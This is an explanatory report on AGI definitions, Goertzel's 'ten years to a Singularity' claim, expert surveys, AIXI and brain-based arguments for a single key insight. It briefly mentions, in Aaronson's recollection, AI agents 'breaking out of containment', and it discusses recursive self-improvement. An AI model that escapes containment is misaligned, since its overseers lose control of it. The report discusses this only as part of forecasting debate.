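# Is artificial general intelligence one key insight away, and could it arrive within ten years?

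## What do "AGI", "the Singularity" and "key insight" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do, rather than a single task such as chess or translation. Since the 2000s, researchers and commentators have argued over two claims about it. The first is that existing AI is only one missing idea, a "key insight", away from AGI. The second is that AGI, or the runaway technological change some people expect to follow it (the Singularity), could come in about ten years if people tried hard enough. Most of those who reject the first claim think either that general intelligence needs many different components working closely together (the integration view) or that it comes mainly from giving much the same method more computation, data and parameters (scaling). Nearly every term in these disputes has several meanings, and people who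 disagree about dates are partly disagreeing about what would count as AGI or the Singularity.

### AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace a human mind in almost any operation. Shane Legg, of Google DeepMind, independently coined the same term in 2001, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel used it as a book title.

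OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has described AGI in two ways, both hard to test. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, objects to both in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She argues that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that "smarter" doesn't specify which humans or which abilities are being compared.

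*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by ability rather than economics, as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both breadth and depth of skill. It tests ten abilities, drawn from a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from a century of test results, and each is worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties, but they propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults and publishing a profile instead of a total. The profile would show whether a system beats the median person at everything or does very well at some things and poorly at others.

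The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, practised forecasters and the public, uses a harder test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it does better than a 90th-percentile professional (someone ahead of nine in ten colleagues, going by 2025 performance) on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks.
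- Running it costs no more than five times what the equivalent human labour costs.

If a company sold a system that did excellent work in law, accounting, programming and most other office jobs, but at ten times the cost of human staff, the system would arguably meet OpenAI's charter definition but fail LEAP's on cost. If the price then fell but the system stayed mediocre in one profession, such as psychotherapy, it would still fail LEAP's definition, because the first condition covers every occupation. If it could not retain anything new from one week to the next, Hendrycks and colleagues would give it at most 90 out of 100, however much money it earned.

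LEAP asked its panellists how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of them will agree that such a system exists, and in which year that will happen if it does. The median expert's answer of 2050 is therefore the year the panel would agree, assuming that it does so before 2100. A footnote in the same publication words the test differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and doesn't mention cost.

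Whether AGI has already arrived depends on how it is defined. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report quoted in Siegler's (2026) *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, although the model had scored very well on the foundation's benchmark. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark covers only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to new problems.

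Others think AI reached AGI years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviews in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the time were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser quotes, would not call a system AGI if it had to read the entire internet first. "AGI by 2036" is therefore already true as Agüera y Arcas uses the term, but still an open question as LEAP uses it.

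From here on, AGI means AI that does at least as well as capable humans across nearly all cognitive work. This definition is somewhat looser than LEAP's test, since it has no price limit and allows for a few occupations where AI still falls short. It is much stricter than "most economically valuable work".

### Superintelligence and the Singularity

A system's generality is separate from how well it performs. Musser's example of a superhuman but narrow system is a pocket calculator, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Superintelligence is AI that is both general and far better than the best humans. Many AGI researchers expected AGI to lead to superintelligence because they saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point".

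The classic argument that AGI would quickly lead to the Singularity comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The modern name for this process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster.

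Good's argument starts from a machine far above human level, so AGI alone does not satisfy its first premise. The argument also includes no estimate of how fast machines would improve. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could be very slow.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the Singularity its popular name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) describes it as the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and existing models of the future stop working. AI was only one of the four routes he considered, along with computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030 and the human era to end shortly after.

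The inventor Ray Kurzweil leaves a longer gap between the two, predicting human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in about 2045. The later date rests largely on hardware trends and a guess about how much computation it would take to disrupt human society, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil's definition of AGI is also unusually demanding. As interpreted in a commentary on JD Supra, a legal news site, it requires matching the top experts in every field at once, which no person has ever done.

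In December 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) notes that the term has no agreed, measurable threshold, so such statements are hard to check. This report uses "the Singularity" to mean the hypothesised period of very fast change after machines exceed human intelligence and improve themselves. AGI could arrive by 2036 without a Singularity, for example if AI matched good professionals and then improved at an ordinary pace.

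### How a current model is made

Arguments about missing ideas are arguments about what to add to the present recipe, which has three stages.

The first is pretraining. Engineers start with an enormous body of text and a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network is given a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. A training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next, and repeats this across the whole body of text. The usual score is log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct piece. With logarithms to base 2, a model that gives the correct piece a probability of one half scores 1, and a model that gives it one eighth scores 3, so lower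 is better.

Agüera y Arcas argues that guessing the next word can produce something like intelligence because the task demands grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. To predict the last line of a worked sum reliably, for instance, a model has to get the sum right. Pretraining gets most of its power from compute, the amount of calculation used, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI told reporters that Astra's training run was its largest yet and used more than 100,000 specialised chips.

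Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, comes next. In the version that produced chatbots around 2022, people compared the model's answers and training favoured the kind they preferred. Since 2024 developers have also set models large numbers of problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The model writes a long attempt, the program marks it, and training makes successful reasoning more likely. Heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* reports an international review's finding that improvements increasingly come from work done after pretraining.

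Finally, developers use the model as an agent. Software around the model, often called a harness, gives it instructions and tools, carries out the actions it chooses and feeds back the results, repeating this cycle until the task is done. Astra works this way across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs, as Franzen (2026) describes in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. Burnell and colleagues point out that measured intelligence therefore depends partly on the harness, much as a person does better at arithmetic with a calculator. They would still test the whole system, since that is what people use.

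The parameters normally stay fixed after training. An agent can keep notes on what happened last week, but the notes do not change its network. Continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from experience without losing earlier skills, is one popular candidate for the missing insight.

### Counting insights

A forum post, *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, quotes one research group's definition of an insight as a fundamental advance in understanding that makes AI more capable without using more resources. This definition usefully separates ideas from resources. It also implies that an insight reduces the resources needed to reach a given capability, so a large enough increase in resources might make up for the lack of one. Whether AGI "needs" a given idea therefore depends on the resources available.

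Counting key insights is harder, because the same advance can count as one idea or several. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog post on how much new research AGI might require, lists six landmark discoveries on the road to current models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer and the large language model in 2017, learning from human feedback in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, shares one entry with the large language model. Yet its designers combined attention (a way for the network to weigh every earlier word when it processes the current one) with several attention units working side by side, shortcut connections between layers, a method for keeping the numbers in range, and a way of marking word order.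 They also dropped the word-by-word processing of earlier designs. Some of these ingredients were already a few years old. A history that divides advances this finely will list scores of insights instead of six.

So we can tell little about how far away AGI is from the phrase "one key insight away" unless the speaker specifies how big the insight is. The blog post estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the likely wait for the next event is about as long as the time since the last one. If *T* years have passed, the chance of another such event within *t* years is *t*/(*T* + *t*). The transformer is nine years old, which gives a 25% chance of something equally important within three years and 53% within ten. For an advance on the scale of deep learning, which is sixteen years old, the ten-year chance is 38%. A single past interval is weak evidence for any of these estimates,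 but the two ten-year figures differ only because they assume insights of different sizes.

An idea can also be necessary without being sufficient. The transformer may well have been necessary for ChatGPT, but ChatGPT took another five years, and the blog post attributes most of that delay to scaling up. People who say AGI is "one insight away" might mean that one more breakthrough would close half the remaining distance, or they might mean that it would close all of it, which is a much stronger claim. This report examines the stronger claim, so "key insight" here means a new idea that is necessary to build AGI at any practical cost and that would leave only known engineering to do.

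### "Will" and "could"

"AGI will arrive by 2036" is a forecast. "AGI could arrive by 2036 if enough effort went into it" is a conditional claim, and the two can come apart in either direction. If *A* is the arrival of AGI by the date and *E* is a very large effort to build it, then

P(*A*) = P(*A* | *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*A* | not *E*) × P(not *E*).

Someone might think that people have a 50% chance of making the effort, and that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving if they do and a 20% chance if they don't. That person's overall forecast is 40%, so they can believe both that AGI would probably arrive if people tried and that it probably won't arrive.

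The conditional claim is much harder to refute than the forecast. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2036, the forecast was wrong, but a defender of the conditional claim can answer that nobody tried hard enough. "Enough effort" therefore has to mean a stated amount of money, people or computation. Otherwise it means whatever amount would have worked. If "could" means only "is not impossible", the claim is almost trivial, so the version worth testing is that AGI would more likely than not arrive, given the effort. Both claims cover December 2026 to December 2036.

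## Who said the Singularity was ten years away, and what happened?

The ten-year claim is mostly Ben Goertzel's. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)", where "positive" means good for people. He repeated the argument in a 2010 essay and used nearly the same title for a 2014 book. He had a stake in the answer because he ran Novamente, a small company that was building its own AGI system and needed funding.

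### The argument

Goertzel first claimed that AI is mainly a problem of thinking. Testing a drug against ageing means waiting for animals to grow old, while building a mind from a good design takes only programmers and computers. He then pointed out that almost nobody was doing this work. Most AI researchers built systems for particular tasks, so decades of slow progress towards general intelligence was weak evidence of how hard it was to achieve.

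Goertzel then argued that people are more likely to solve a problem if they believe it can be solved. He gave the example of George Dantzig, later a famous mathematician, who arrived late to a statistics class at Berkeley in 1939 and copied two unsolved problems off the blackboard. Dantzig thought they were homework and solved both. Goertzel also pointed to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb in about three years once the US government had committed to it.

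If all this is right, AGI might be cheap. Goertzel thought that funding a dozen or so of the right people, or a hundred small teams, might be enough.

Goertzel (2007) said in a talk that powerful AGI could quite possibly arrive by 2020 if funders made a concerted effort, although he joked that he had pulled the year almost out of a hat. He said Novamente could do it in five years "if we got enough funding and everything went right". The company then had three people working full time on a system that was perhaps 40% built, and they were teaching a simulated character to play fetch. He expected the main alternative, copying the workings of the brain, to take until about 2040. He considered his own approach riskier, because the designs might fail, but potentially much faster, because it didn't depend on progress in neuroscience.

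Kurzweil's forecast of a Singularity in 2045 was unconditional, whereas Goertzel was saying how soon it could come if people changed their behaviour. In the 2026 podcast interview *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Liron Shapira asked Goertzel how Kurzweil could have known that people would try exactly hard enough for his forecast to come true. Goertzel replied that Kurzweil's trend curves already reflected the usual habit of investing heavily in a technology only after it has been shown to work. Goertzel could therefore consistently accept Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI at the world's normal pace and still believe that a determined effort would have achieved it by 2016.

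### What other AGI researchers thought

In March 2009 Goertzel and two colleagues questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers working on general intelligence. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) lists eleven academics (six of them PhD students), six lead researchers at independent AI or information technology organisations, two researchers at large corporations, a non-profit administrator and a patent attorney. Seventeen were actively doing AI research.

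The survey asked when AI would pass the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass as human), solve problems as well as a third-grade pupil, do Nobel-quality science and go beyond human level. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Respondents agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones, but agreed on little else about the order. One warned that a program might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing alone, without being as intelligent as a child, which is much the same complaint people still make about benchmark scores.

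The survey also tested the "if we try" part by asking respondents to imagine $100 billion a year going into AGI research, though a typo meant that some saw $1 billion instead. Either figure is far more than the roughly $200 million a year that Goertzel's hundred teams of ten people would cost, assuming $200,000 a person. Respondents changed their predicted dates by only a few years in response to the extra money, which would still leave the median for the Turing test in the 2030s.

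These respondents largely agreed with Goertzel about how to spend research money, but doubted that it would bring results nearly as fast as he hoped. Many said that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers, which large budgets do not buy. Several thought that massive funding would slow the field down, because scholars would turn to administration and making money. Several also preferred modest grants to many groups over a single programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and noted that Japan's well-funded Fifth Generation computer project had failed after committing to one approach. The published paper, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), also reports that a majority favoured combining several techniques over relying on any one.

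AI Impacts points out that people who attend an AGI conference, as his experts did, are probably unusually optimistic about AGI. At a 2006 meeting of mostly mainstream AI academics, 41% of those polled said computers would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen. Even at the 2009 Singularity Summit, an annual gathering of people interested in the subject, only about a fifth of the audience raised their hands when a speaker asked who expected AGI within ten years, as The New Atlantis (2009) reported from the event.

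### Do the steps hold up?

The claim that AI needs thought more than experiment has held up worst, partly because of what Goertzel himself has said. He told Shapira that researchers probably need large-scale computing to run the experiments that would improve their learning algorithms. He also said that Kurzweil's forecast, which depends on computers approaching the brain's processing power in the late 2020s, was roughly on track. If AGI needs hardware of that kind, more thought in 2006 would not have produced it by 2016. Goertzel could reply that a better design would have needed less hardware, but that argument depends on his having had such a design.

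His claim that the field neglected human-level AI is better supported. Baum and colleagues likewise describe it as taking up only a fraction of the field's efforts. The reason is less clear. Researchers may have overlooked a tractable problem, or they may have tried it, failed and moved on to something they could do. When Goertzel spoke about ambiguity in human language at the 2009 summit, the reporter for The New Atlantis complained that AI researchers had been trying to solve that problem since the field began. I count that as some evidence of difficulty, whatever the size of the effort.

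The Dantzig story has a selection problem, because nobody tells stories about the students who mistook open problems for homework and failed to solve them. Dantzig's two problems also turned out to be solvable with the statistics he already knew, though he could not have known that in advance. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried something similarly ambitious and failed. At twelve, he set out to write a program that would pass the Turing test. By his own account, he built a nice interface but got stuck on the part that was supposed to understand the question. Confidence may well help people with problems that are nearly solvable, but it doesn't help them identify those problems.

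The Manhattan Project is a poor match for a different reason. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and by the time the project began in 1942 they understood the chain reaction well enough to calculate roughly what a bomb would need. AI researchers had no comparable theory of intelligence. Goertzel would dispute this, since he holds that the necessary ideas are already in the AI literature and only need to be integrated. The analogy works only if he is right. If an essential idea was still missing in 2006, a crash programme could have searched for it, but nobody could have set a date for finding it. The project also employed more than 100,000 people, so it is a weak precedent for funding a dozen.

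The chance that at least one of the hundred small teams succeeds depends heavily on whether they would fail for the same reason. If each team has an independent 1% chance of success, that chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But if every team needs the same missing idea or the same unavailable hardware, they will mostly succeed or fail together, and the chance could be little better than a single team's.

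### "The Singularity Is Far"

Aaronson, a theorist of computation, wrote one of the clearest objections of the period, *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He was answering Kurzweil, but his main point applies with more force to a ten-year deadline. In his field, he explained, people can often state a problem exactly and know what would count as a solution, yet have no idea how to find one. They learn to ask which easier question they would have to answer first. For human-level AI, he thought, there were vastly easier questions that nobody could answer yet, so nobody could say anything useful about how far away it was. Pressed for a guess, he expected "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", while allowing for surprises.

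Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, replied in the comments that Aaronson was treating ignorance as knowledge that AI was far off. He argued that a problem feels very hard to anyone who doesn't know how to solve it, however close the solution is. Heavier-than-air flight, he wrote, still looked fifty years away or impossible when it was five years away. This seems right as a criticism of Aaronson's "centuries or millennia", an estimate that also fits badly with his own remark about the fog. But it doesn't support Goertzel, because someone who can't tell how far away the solution is can't know that it is ten years away.

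Aaronson has since changed his mind. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalls that twenty years ago he and his colleagues would have asked to be woken when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved major mathematical problems. He now writes that "the wild prophecies have come true". The 2008 argument was probably wrong to assume that the easier questions had to come first. Engineers have built systems that hold conversations and prove theorems without anyone first explaining what understanding is.

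### After the deadline

Three of Goertzel's talks point to 2016, with the number of years left falling as the date approached. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* gives his 2007 title as "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity—If We Really, Really Try", and at the 2009 summit he said he had seven years left. Strictly, a ten-year estimate that depends on effort should stay at ten years until the effort begins. The New Atlantis's reporter noted the caveat about really trying, and that Goertzel ended by asking for money and C++ programmers.

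In 2008, Novamente released part of its code as free software under the name OpenCog. OpenCog was meant to let several kinds of AI work together on one shared store of knowledge. No project, including OpenCog, had produced AGI by 2016 or 2020, and today's leading models are large neural networks that other organisations trained. Goertzel told UX Magazine that one of his two main projects is now Hyperon, OpenCog's successor, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning (programs that improve by simulated natural selection).

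OpenCog was only one project, so its failure is weak evidence about what a hundred teams could have done. DeepMind and OpenAI are a better test. DeepMind set out in 2010 to build general intelligence and had hundreds of staff by 2017, and OpenAI started in 2015 with a similar aim and wealthy backers. If a dozen or so of the right people were enough, the ten years presumably began by 2015 and ended by 2025, but AGI had not arrived by then. Goertzel could say that these were the wrong people, or that they had the wrong designs. That may be true, but his claim would then be about whose design is right rather than how much effort is needed.

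Meanwhile, the effort Goertzel had in mind seems to have grown. According to Chace, in *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, Goertzel said around 2023 that humanity could have had AGI by now but hadn't really tried. This time he drew a comparison with the bank rescue after 2008, which Chace puts at $4 trillion, and thought governments should find that kind of money for AGI or for longer lives. That sum is thousands of times the cost of a hundred small teams.

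Goertzel gave Shapira a similar answer in 2026. He said the species "certainly didn't" try, because the people who controlled the resources saw no reason to until ChatGPT. He also remembered the title of the old talk as "Human Level AGI in 10 Years", which is a weaker claim than a Singularity in ten years. The difference is small for him, because he expects a human-level system to become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months. Shapira conceded that trying harder might have taken "a few years off the timeline", which is about what the AGI-09 respondents had said.

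Goertzel's recent forecasts have stayed within a fairly narrow range. At a 2024 summit in Panama, he thought 2029 or 2030 most likely and 2027 possible (Al-Sibai, *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*). In January 2026, he gave 2027–28 as his best guess and called AGI within the year "possible, not probable" (Goertzel, 2026, *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*). He gave Shapira a date of 2029, with a range from 2027 to 2032. He still doubts that scaling up language models will be enough, and would use them as a source of knowledge for a system built around something else.

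In January, Goertzel predicted that AI would contribute to long-standing open problems in mathematics during 2026, possibly including the Millennium Prize problems. In November, AI helped produce a machine-checked proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. By September, Goertzel was describing AI as close to human-level generality in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). But when OpenAI's president and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, objected in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither had named a definition or a test.

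The Singularity of the original title has not happened either, at least if it means machines taking over the process of discovery. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says a threshold "has clearly been crossed", but also that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

Goertzel's claim is easier to test now that he thinks humanity is really trying to build AGI. Ten years from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is late 2032, which is also the far end of the range he gave Shapira. If AGI has not arrived by then, he will no longer be able to explain the delay by saying that nobody tried.

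## Why might general intelligence rest on one idea?

Goertzel wanted to combine ideas that he thought researchers already had. Others think the central idea is still missing, or that it exists in theory but nobody has found a practical version. Their reasons come from mathematics, neuroscience, genetics and philosophy, and they don't all have the same idea in mind.

### A one-line formula

The mathematical case starts from a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions from experts and condensed them into a single ability, achieving goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

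Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward, possibly with some randomness. Chess could be one, and so could a maze or a job.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate, provided the total reward never exceeds 1.
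- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A typical random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself.
- Υ(π), the total, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

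The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of complexity, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to build in Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts. They point out that IQ tests also rely on this principle. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and continues with 58.

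IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very badly on this measure. Suppose chess takes 1,000 bits to describe and some trivial game takes 10. Playing perfect chess adds 2^(−1000) to an agent's score, which is practically nothing, while a crude learner that gets half the reward in the trivial game adds about 0.0005 to its score.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he named AIXI. It chooses each action as follows:

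1. Find every program that would have produced all the observations and rewards so far, given the agent's past actions.
2. Give each program a weight that halves with every bit of its length.
3. Use the weighted programs to predict the rewards from every possible course of action, up to some number of steps ahead.
4. Take the first action of the best course, discard the programs that predicted the result wrongly, and start again.

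None of these steps is specific to language, vision or any other skill. AIXI would learn French and chess by the same procedure. It would also experiment when experiments were worthwhile, because ruling out wrong programs can bring more reward later. So if Legg and Hutter have defined intelligence correctly, general intelligence rests on one short idea, or perhaps two. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) count two in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, a method of prediction and a method of planning.

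AIXI can't run on any computer. To find the shortest program that fits the observations, you would have to try all the shorter ones, but some of those never finish, and there is no general way to identify them in advance. Hutter therefore also described a version that considers only programs up to *l* bits long and gives each *t* steps. It needs on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps for every decision. Even for a limit of 1,000 bits, the equivalent of 125 characters of text, 2^*l* is about 10^301, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

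Any practical version has to take shortcuts, and finding good ones may be most of the difficulty. Veness and colleagues replaced the list of all programs with a method that predicts the next bit from recent bits, and replaced exhaustive planning with a sample of possible futures. Their agent learned noughts and crosses and a three-card form of poker on an ordinary workstation, though near-perfect poker took about five million rounds of interaction. In a version of Pac-Man that hid most of the maze, it learned to look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. That one program learned all these games favours the idea, but the games are tiny problems compared with an office job.

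In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg proved that some of this complexity is unavoidable. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, a slightly longer program can run the predictor and always output the opposite bit. This produces a fairly simple sequence that the predictor gets wrong every time. A program that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must therefore be about that complex itself, even with unlimited time and data.

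This is a weaker objection than it seems, because AGI doesn't need to learn every possible sequence. Legg also shows that a very simple predictor can learn to predict some sequences far more complex than itself. A short program could therefore be enough for the patterns that occur in our world, but someone would have to find out which patterns those are and design the program to favor them.

The starting assumptions pose a similar problem. A program's length depends on the programming language, or "reference machine", used to write it. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed machines that make AIXI behave absurdly. One of them gives a high weight to a world in which any departure from some arbitrary routine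 brings zero reward forever. AIXI then sticks to the routine as long as it yields even a small reward, and never discovers that leaving it wouldn't have ended its rewards. Leike and Hutter could also choose the machine so as to push AIXI's intelligence score close to the minimum and almost any other agent's close to the maximum. The formula therefore gives sensible answers only if the agent starts with sensible expectations, which the formula doesn't supply.

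AIXI's defenders can reply that an ideal is useful even if nobody can build it. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which explains engines without providing the plans for one. They also suggest that training a huge network to predict text roughly approximates AIXI's prediction step. But they call the arguments for this "neither complete nor conclusive", and concede that the theory hasn't been the main driver of modern AI. AIXI also isn't part of the world it models, so it cannot reason properly about other agents like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment.

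The theory makes it plausible that intelligence has a simple description. But an idea that takes 10^301 steps to apply is not a key insight in the sense used here, because putting it into practice would require much more than known engineering.

### One circuit, repeated

The brain is the only working example of general intelligence. Most of what people think of as intelligence, including language and planning, depends heavily on the neocortex, a folded sheet of tissue a few millimetres thick. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that this sheet repeats essentially the same small circuit throughout. On his account, one area handles sight and another handles touch mainly because they receive different inputs.

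If Mountcastle was right, there may be one learning algorithm that works for nearly everything, and AI researchers could copy it. The online essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces this view to him and contrasts it with the theory that the brain is a messy collection of evolved modules, each working in its own way.

*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes the most famous evidence, which comes from ferrets. Researchers operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus (the brain's relay station) that normally passes on sound. The auditory cortex therefore received signals from the eyes. When the animals grew up, patches of their auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, as patches of visual cortex normally do. Its internal connections also came to resemble those of visual cortex, although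 the researchers had not operated on the cortex itself.

In a follow-up experiment, researchers trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets could still detect light after the researchers destroyed the normal visual pathway, but mostly lost this ability when the researchers then destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

Jeff Hawkins, an inventor of handheld computers who later founded the brain-research company Numenta, built his 2004 book *On Intelligence* around Mountcastle's proposal. He argued that the whole neocortex does one job, storing patterns and using them to predict what comes next. He later proposed that every cortical column (a small vertical slice of the neocortex) learns its own models of objects, and that the brain recognises an object by, in effect, taking a vote among the columns. Hawkins believes that understanding this one circuit would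 solve most of the problem of building intelligent machines.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher trained in physics, defended a similar view in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity* (2020), though he has since added a warning that the essay contains mistakes. He gives other parts of the brain a larger role. In his account, the cortex learns from scratch, while older structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem direct it toward what is worth learning about and determine what counts as good or bad. For instance, a baby's cortex may be able to learn any language, but something has to draw its attention to speech first.

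Makin and Krakauer accept the ferret results but think people have read far too much into them. The ferrets only had to notice a light, so the experiment doesn't show that they could use their rewired cortex to tell one shape from another. Auditory and visual cortex were also much alike before the surgery, with the same basic arrangement of inputs and local connections. Nobody knows whether the result would have been the same if the surgeons had sent the visual signals to prefrontal cortex, which is built differently.

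Early brain damage also suggests that areas of cortex are not freely interchangeable. Many babies who have a stroke around birth are left with lifelong disabilities, whereas they should recover well if other areas could freely take over. Language is a partial exception, since some children whose left hemisphere was damaged go on to speak normally. But Makin and Krakauer point out that the right-hemisphere areas these children use already do some language processing in healthy people.

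This objection weakens the idea of an all-purpose cortex more than the idea of a shared algorithm. Makin and Krakauer explain the ferret results by saying that both areas perform a similar operation on whatever signals reach them. This is close to what Mountcastle proposed, at least for the areas that first receive sensory input. Even the known differences in cortical structure may be refinements. A contributor to a forum discussion, *How homogeneous is the neocortex?*, notes that other mammals can see without the extra layers found in the primary visual cortex of primates.

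The structures outside the cortex are a bigger problem for the view that general intelligence rests on one idea. About four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which has a different circuit and helps to coordinate movement. The basal ganglia help to select actions. The hippocampus is essential for forming lasting memories of facts and events. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of it from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison's measured intelligence stayed normal, but for the remaining 55 years of his life he could hardly form a new memory of that kind. An AI that copied only the cortical algorithm might have the same disability. GPT-5 scored zero on the part of Hendrycks and colleagues' test that measures the storage of new long-term memories.

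Hawkins and Byrnes can fairly answer that a machine doesn't need most of this equipment. It needs neither hunger nor a heartbeat, and a few people born without a cerebellum live fairly independent lives. But a memory system and some source of goals are harder to leave out. When we add those and the right initial wiring between cortical areas, the brain looks like evidence for one very important idea plus several others.

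### What fits in a genome

The human brain grows from DNA, which limits how much information its design can contain. The human genome is about 3.1 billion base pairs long. Each position holds one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome holds 6.2 billion bits, or roughly 775 megabytes. That has to cover the liver and the immune system as well as the brain. Much of the genome also seems to do little. If a tenth of it matters, the useful part is under 80 megabytes.

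The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. The genome has about one bit for every 16,000 of them, so it can't specify them individually. It must contain rules for growing the brain and for adjusting the connections through experience.

The comparison with chimpanzees gives a smaller number. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at around 35 million single letters, which at 2 bits each comes to about 9 megabytes. Recording their positions too would bring the total to roughly 40 megabytes. Inserted, deleted and duplicated stretches add more. But about half the changes happened in the chimpanzee lineage, and many of the rest have no effect or affect something other than the brain.

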